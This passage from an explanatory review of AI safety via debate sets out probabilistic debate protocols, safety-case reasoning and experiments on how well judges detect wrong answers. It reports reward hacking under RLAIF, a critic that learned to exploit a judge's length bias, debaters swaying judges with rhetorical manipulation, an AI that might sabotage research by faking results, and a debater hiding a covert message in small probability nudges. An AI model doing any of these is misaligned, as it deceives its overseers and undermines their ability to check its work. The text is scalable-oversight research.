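4. The protocol works out what these new probabilities imply about the original claim. If Bob's first figure was off in the direction that Alice named, she gains points and he loses them. If it was off in the other direction, she loses.
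5. Alice picks a subclaim, and the process repeats with that. In the last round, the protocol compares Bob's figure with a human judgement.

Suppose Alice defends a false claim with ten subclaims, of which nine are true and one is false, and neither debater can tell which. In the older form of debate, Bob has to attack one of them and will probably choose a true one. In the newer form, he can reply that exactly one of the ten is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. Each subclaim then has a probability of 90%, but the original claim has a probability of zero because it needs all ten to be true. If Bob gave the original claim a probability near zero at the start, his figures are consistent and Alice gains almost nothing. She can then pick a subclaim that Bob has misjudged, but she will probably pick a true one, for which 90% is only slightly too low. If she obfuscates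 again at the next level, Bob's figure will be wrong by only about one percentage point. Her reward depends on the size of his error, so she gains very little by obfuscating.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that Bob can find good enough probabilities with only moderately more computation than Alice uses, if she divides each claim into a small number of parts. The computation required grows exponentially with that number.

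The drawback is that Bob can give the same reply when all ten subclaims are true. Each of his probabilities is then only ten points too low, yet together they make a true claim look false. To rule this out, the protocol needs arguments whose conclusions don't depend so delicately on their parts. If each subclaim differs from the truth with probability at most ε, a stable argument satisfies

probability that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε

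for some small number ρ. With ten subclaims that must all be true, ρ is 10, and it rises with every subclaim added. Compare an argument that a drug works because two thirds of the published studies found it effective. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are. The first version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the error and corrected it.

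Alice needs only one stable argument for a true answer. If she has none, she loses even though she is right, because the protocol can't distinguish an unstable true argument from an unstable false one. A lack of stable arguments therefore makes debate less useful but doesn't let false answers win. This makes the obfuscation problem much less serious, but only for questions that have stable arguments. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that existing forms of debate may still fail on tasks without clear criteria for success, because they have no good way to combine correlated pieces of evidence.

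The new protocol does not address manipulation of the judge, since its proof assumes that the human judgement in the last round is correct. It also lacks the protection of cross-examination, so Alice can again use a term in different senses in different subclaims. Its designers would like to combine the two methods but have not yet.

### Allowing for judges who are wrong

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, made debate's dependence on human judgement explicit. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Theirs is for an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by faking results. The case needs a premise they call "good human input", that human judges, or models simulating them, reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions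 they are asked in debates. Random mistakes should cancel out during training, so the premise is mainly about systematic human errors, which a debater can learn to exploit.

Buhl and colleagues suggest testing the premise by running trial debates in fields such as mathematics and comparing the verdicts with known answers. They caution that judges who do well in mathematics may do badly elsewhere, that some biases are still unknown, and that nobody knows how much systematic error is too much. They expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case to secure.

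In the meantime they limit what they ask of debate, excluding questions that involve value judgements and considering only settings in which a system would need many bad actions to cause a disaster. This avoids much of what worried Armstrong about hellworlds and about values that form during a debate. But a debater could still find one weakness in the judges that it can exploit every time. The sketch requires the system's final research paper to pass several debates in a row, but if the judges share a blind spot, repeating the debate won't reveal it.

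In May 2025 Irving, who co-wrote the sketch, proposed a way to reduce this dependence in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*. He was responding to the sketch and to a research agenda from the AI company Anthropic, both of which had identified systematic human error as a weak point. Suppose people are wrong on at most 1% of questions, but nobody knows which. Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob that it is false. Before the debate, Bob chooses a rule that picks out up to 1% of all questions. Whenever the debate puts one of those to the judge, Bob may replace the judge's answer with any answer he likes. An all-knowing Bob could cancel every mistake that helps Alice. He could also overturn correct answers, so Alice would lose if her argument depended on one surprising judgement, and would win only if it still held whichever 1% of the judge's answers Bob replaced.

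The proposal depends on which questions the 1% refers to. People might be wrong on only 1% of the questions they ordinarily meet, while trained debaters steer almost every debate into that 1%. Irving acknowledges that a low error rate on ordinary questions would then not make debate safe. Developers could instead measure errors on the questions that trained debaters ask. They can observe those questions, but they would still have to assume that people answer nearly all of them correctly. Bowkis and colleagues, including Irving, argue in their 2026 paper that a similar danger arises when AI systems do safety research, because optimisation concentrates the systems' mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. Armstrong's argument about siren worlds uses much the same reasoning.

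Bob's rule would also be far too large to write down, so Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob before the debate and asking it, question by question, whether to reject the judge's answer. The copy would have to work out a great deal in advance. In the comments, Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor to LessWrong, asked how anyone could set the 1% figure when many questions have no known answer to check against. Wei Dai also suspected that the figure might give Bob too much power, because the judgements relevant to any one difficult question are a tiny fraction of all possible questions, and Bob might be able to overturn all of them.

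Irving addressed only how to set the figure. Developers could sometimes estimate the error rate by giving larger teams of experts more time. Otherwise they could raise Bob's allowance until it began to obstruct useful work, then lower it a little, which Irving admitted "isn't amazing". The allowance would then reflect how much usefulness the developers were willing to give up, and the judges might still be wrong more often than it allows for.

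## Where the two sides part, and what the tests show

Experiments can measure how often judges go wrong, at least on questions with known answers. Since 2024, several teams have had AI models debate such questions, with people or other AI models as judges. Their results are relevant to both of Armstrong's claims, that debaters can manipulate the judge and that the honest debater is not guaranteed an advantage.

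### Does an opponent's rebuttal protect the judge?

In most of these experiments, the judge picks one of two answers, and the experimenters measure how often the judge is right. They compare debate with an unaided judge and with consultancy, where an adviser argues for an assigned answer that is right half the time. A judge who always believes the adviser therefore scores 50%, the same as guessing. This makes consultancy easy to beat, so an unaided judge is often the harder baseline.

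In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked questions about science fiction stories that the debaters could read and the judges could not. Copies of OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo argued for three rounds and could quote from the story. Software checked each quotation and marked the accurate ones for the judge.

| Judges | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
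|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The human result falls just short of the 90% that Barnes and Christiano aimed for. It comes from 21 people whom the researchers trained and selected, so less careful judges might do worse. The result counts against Armstrong's first claim, since the dishonest debater rarely misled these judges. Khan and colleagues found that in 67% of the debates that human judges got wrong, the honest debater had picked poor quotations, and in 25% the judge had misread the debate or missed key evidence. The honest debater did sometimes lose, as Armstrong's second claim says it can, but mostly because it argued badly.

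Much of the judges' accuracy came from the verified quotations, which, like the revealed coins in the feature debates, could be selective but not false. Letting the debaters also argue in their own words helped the dishonest side and made model judges less accurate than when they saw only the quotations. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, tested the value of rebuttal more directly, again with hidden stories and a model as judge. They showed the judge two opposing cases whose advocates had never seen each other's arguments. This closed most of the gap between consultancy and debate, so seeing both cases mattered more than seeing the rebuttals.

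Debate looked weaker when the judge could see everything the debaters saw. When Khan and colleagues used the same model as judge and debaters, debate did worse than the model working alone on nine of ten question sets. Claude 2, a weaker model, did no better with debates between copies of GPT-4 than without them.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, examined this difference across nine tasks, using only models as judges and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debaters. Debate beat consultancy throughout. In the three tasks with a hidden text, it also beat answering unaided for every judge except the weakest, though judges did better still if they could simply read the text. In the five text-only tasks with nothing hidden, which covered mathematics, logic and general knowledge, the results depended on the judge:

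| Judge | Debate compared with answering unaided |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (the weakest) | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (same model as the debaters) | Worse |

The sixth task without a hidden text, which used images, showed no significant difference either.

Some of the failures support Armstrong's first claim. Kenton and colleagues read 12 debates from the 2024 experiments in which their strongest judge had chosen the wrong answer to a logic puzzle. In 11, the judge had made a logical error, often after the honest debater had pointed out the flaw in the opponent's argument. In half of another 12 failures on questions about common misconceptions, the dishonest debater won by interpreting an ambiguous question to suit its answer.

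The same experiments also showed a clear benefit from having an opponent. When an adviser without an opponent chose its own answer, as a trained system would, judges believed that answer about as readily when it was wrong as when it was right. Adding an opponent led them to reject far more of the wrong answers, but also some right ones.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) suggests when an objection will help. One model solved a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model that could see the whole problem judged it. In three of five combinations of models, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points over consultancy, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. In the other two, the critic made no difference. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognising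 wrong answers and the judge checked its objections instead of just repeating them, but five combinations are too few to establish a rule.

Elasky and colleagues also found that removing every round after the critic's first statement made no measurable difference. Extra rounds had not helped in either of the 2024 comparisons. So far, most of the protection seems to come from the first objection, although in theory the later rounds matter because they narrow the disagreement.

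Debate can help people judge more accurately even when there is no hidden text. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues recruited members of the public to judge debates between copies of Claude Opus 4.5 about unfamiliar developments in science and technology. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, while a separate group given consultancy stayed at about 50%. The debate group had more room to improve because it started ten points lower, and its judges were still wrong more than 40% of the time. Among model judges without implanted beliefs, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered that of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, from 72% to 48%. An opponent can therefore reduce the risk in Armstrong's first claim, but debate makes some judges less accurate.

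### Does honesty gain as debaters become more persuasive?

Collman expected stronger debaters to make verdicts less reliable, and Irving and his coauthors hoped for the opposite. Khan and colleagues tested this by making debaters more persuasive without training them. A model wrote up to 32 versions of an argument, for example, and another model picked the most convincing. They then entered 20 debaters in a tournament and rated them as chess players are rated. If two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, the first should win with probability

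1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)),

so a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time.

Each debater received separate ratings for defending right and wrong answers. The rating for right answers was higher, and the gap grew as debaters became more persuasive overall. The model judges also became more accurate. More persuasive consultants made the judges less accurate, because they improved most at defending wrong answers. A smaller test of debate with human judges had a similar result, with less accurate verdicts when the debaters were weaker models.

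These results count against Armstrong's second claim. In their 2024 experiments, Kenton and colleagues also found that right answers were easier to defend, but on tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge, this advantage did not clearly grow as debaters became more persuasive. Developers had trained the models in both studies to be honest, and some models gave up when told to defend a falsehood. A system willing to deceive might argue for falsehoods more effectively.

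Arnesen and colleagues went further and trained debaters to win. They had copies of a small model, Llama 3 8B, debate each other about stories the judge couldn't see, and rewarded arguments that raised the judge's confidence in the debater's side. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that they had adjusted using human verdicts. Its accuracy rose by four percentage points after the debaters were trained, but training consultants to persuade it brought no such gain. This is further evidence against Armstrong's second claim, although the judge was much more capable than the debaters and its only disadvantage was not having the story.

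*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of the original proposal. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model learns from an AI judge's approval. The researchers trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems using the verdicts of a weaker Gemini model, and gave neither model the correct answers. When the model trained without an opponent, the judge's approval kept rising while the share of correct answers peaked and then fell. When the same model also learned to act as a critic, the judge remained about as good at telling right answers from wrong ones, and accuracy peaked slightly higher and stayed high for much longer.

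| Training signal | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge who also hears a critic | 74.7% |
| The correct answers themselves | 77.3% |

The judging model solved only 66.7% of these problems itself, so the system it supervised had overtaken it.

This success depended on limiting the critic to 150 words. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Both of Armstrong's claims came true in those runs, with a model as judge, since the critic exploited a bias and correct solutions lost. In the 2026 paper, Kenton and colleagues write that debate training probably leads to this outcome unless designers restrict the debaters. However, the limit can also stop an honest critic from explaining a real flaw properly. Kenton and colleagues add that another team, led by Wells,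 trained debaters in a similar way and saw accuracy improve even as the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

None of these trends includes debaters far more capable than their judge. A trend among weaker debaters can show that ordinary gains in skill help the honest side, but Armstrong worries about tricks that only a very powerful search would find. Extrapolation is also risky. In the 2026 training runs, the model without an opponent also improved at first, and anyone who had stopped measuring at its peak would have missed the decline. Debate may not decline in the same way, but developers would have to keep checking verdicts against known answers as debaters improve, and they have no such answers for the questions on which they most need debate.

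### Can debaters exploit predictable biases?

Sensitivity to length is one of several known weaknesses in model judges. Khan and colleagues found that their judges also favoured answers in certain positions and sometimes believed unverified quotations even after being told not to. Researchers can limit word counts and swap the order of the answers, but a debater trained to win may find weaknesses that researchers don't know about.

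In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested whether rhetorical tricks also work on people. They used AI models to write debates about four detective stories. One debater accused the culprit, and the other accused the innocent suspect whom readers had most often thought guilty. Each debater described the case, made its accusation and gave a rebuttal, using only facts from the story. The judges had not read the story.

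To separate wording from content, the researchers gave the models two plans. The content plan set what each turn would argue and which evidence it would use, and the style plan set how to word it. The researchers then rewrote one side's accusation and rebuttal in one of four ways.

| Manipulation | What changed | Shift toward the side using it |
|---|---|---|
| Jargon | Technical or legal-sounding wording | 7.2 points |
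| Fallacies | Flawed reasoning, such as a false dilemma | 7.1 points |
| Anchoring | Where earlier information reappeared in the argument | 9.2 points |
| Verbosity | A longer case with an extra supporting reason | 11.1 points |

Only the first two kept the original content plan. Of these, a fallacy changes the reasoning as well as the wording, so jargon best isolates the effect of wording.

The study used 64 altered debates, with each manipulation applied to either side in two versions, and four unaltered ones. The final analysis covered 369 people, who each judged one debate and earned a bonus for identifying the culprit. They chose the first speaker's suspect 67% of the time when the first speaker used a manipulation, and 50% when the second speaker did. A manipulation gained its user roughly half of that difference. In the full analysis, the gain was 8.6 percentage points, with a 95%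 confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. No single manipulation had a statistically significant effect, because too few people judged each one, so the study doesn't establish that wording alone sways judges.

The combined result is direct evidence for Armstrong's first claim when the judges are people. It is less informative about the second, because an honest debater could use the same tricks. If training taught both sides to use them, the effects might cancel out, but no debate in the study had manipulation on both sides.

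A more important limitation is that the opponent never responded to the manipulation. Liu and colleagues rewrote only one side's turns and kept the other side's text from the unaltered debate. Nobody told the judge that an argument rested on a false dilemma or that the jargon added nothing, although Irving and Askell's defence of debate relies on such objections. The experiment therefore shows that people are vulnerable to manipulation when the opponent doesn't point it out.

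There is slight evidence that a warning might help. The 88 people who correctly identified the manipulated side chose its suspect 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. But participants answered the questions about bias after giving their verdict, and someone who has just rejected an argument may be more likely to call it biased.

The researchers also kept only manipulations that moved at least one of six AI judges in the intended direction and none in the opposite direction. The estimate therefore applies to tricks that already looked promising, which are closer to what a debater searching for a way to win would use than to ordinary rhetoric. However, these debaters were told to use them. The long-winded critic in the 2026 training runs shows that a model can learn such a trick from reward alone, at least against a model judge.

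Speaking order seemed to matter even more. Judges were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when that debater spoke second. Each story had a fixed speaking order, so this compares two stories with two others, and the gap may partly reflect how hard each story was. The two figures average little more than 50%, which suggests that these debates did little to help judges find the culprit, and people with so little to go on may be easier to sway.

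Using several judges is one possible defence. Carro and colleagues combined the verdicts of small groups of people, giving more weight to confident judges, and the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Panels of models showed no significant gain from voting. Voting can even magnify a bias that the judges share. If each judge is right 55% of the time and a manipulation lowers that to 46%, a large panel of independent judges would go from almost always right to almost always wrong.

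A debater may also influence the judge without changing the verdict. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, studied this possibility mathematically, using an idealised program as the judge and no people or language models. In their example, a debater argues correctly that a bridge is unsafe. Many true arguments would win, so the debater can choose those that also suggest neglected maintenance, which the judge was not asked about.

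Their model uses an earlier version of debate with cross-examination. At each step of a long computation, Alice reports the probability that the next digit is 1. Bob can dispute any figure, and the judge then checks it by sampling. Samples vary, so the judge has to tolerate small errors. Alice can use that tolerance to send a hidden message by raising every figure slightly for "yes" or lowering every figure slightly for "no".

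Holland and colleagues proved that Alice's chance of winning hardly changes if each nudge Δ is smaller than 1/(16d), where d is larger for computations that are more sensitive to small errors. Over T steps, the information she reveals about the message grows at least in proportion to

Δ² × T

until the judge has enough to work out the whole message. The smallest value of d in their theorem is 150, which keeps each nudge below 1/2,400. At that size, Δ² × T reaches 1 after about 5.8 million steps. No spoken debate lasts that long, but a computation can.

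Their proposed remedy lets Bob challenge the average error over the last W steps as well as any single figure. Averaging mostly cancels random errors but leaves a steady nudge in place. If Alice nudges every figure by at least 1/(d√W), she wins at most one time in 150, while an honest Alice defending a true claim still wins at least 60% of the time. W must exceed 256 steps before this guarantee covers nudges that the original rule let through, and a larger W means more checking for the judge. The test also detects only steady nudges. If Alice alternately raised and lowered her figures in a prearranged pattern, the average error would be close to zero, but anyone who knew the pattern could still read the message.

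This model doesn't address either of Armstrong's claims, since Alice can keep winning with a correct answer. The danger comes from what an honest system chooses to show, so it is closer to the danger of siren worlds. The theorem measures how much the debate reveals about the hidden message, whether or not a judge would notice that message or be misled by it.
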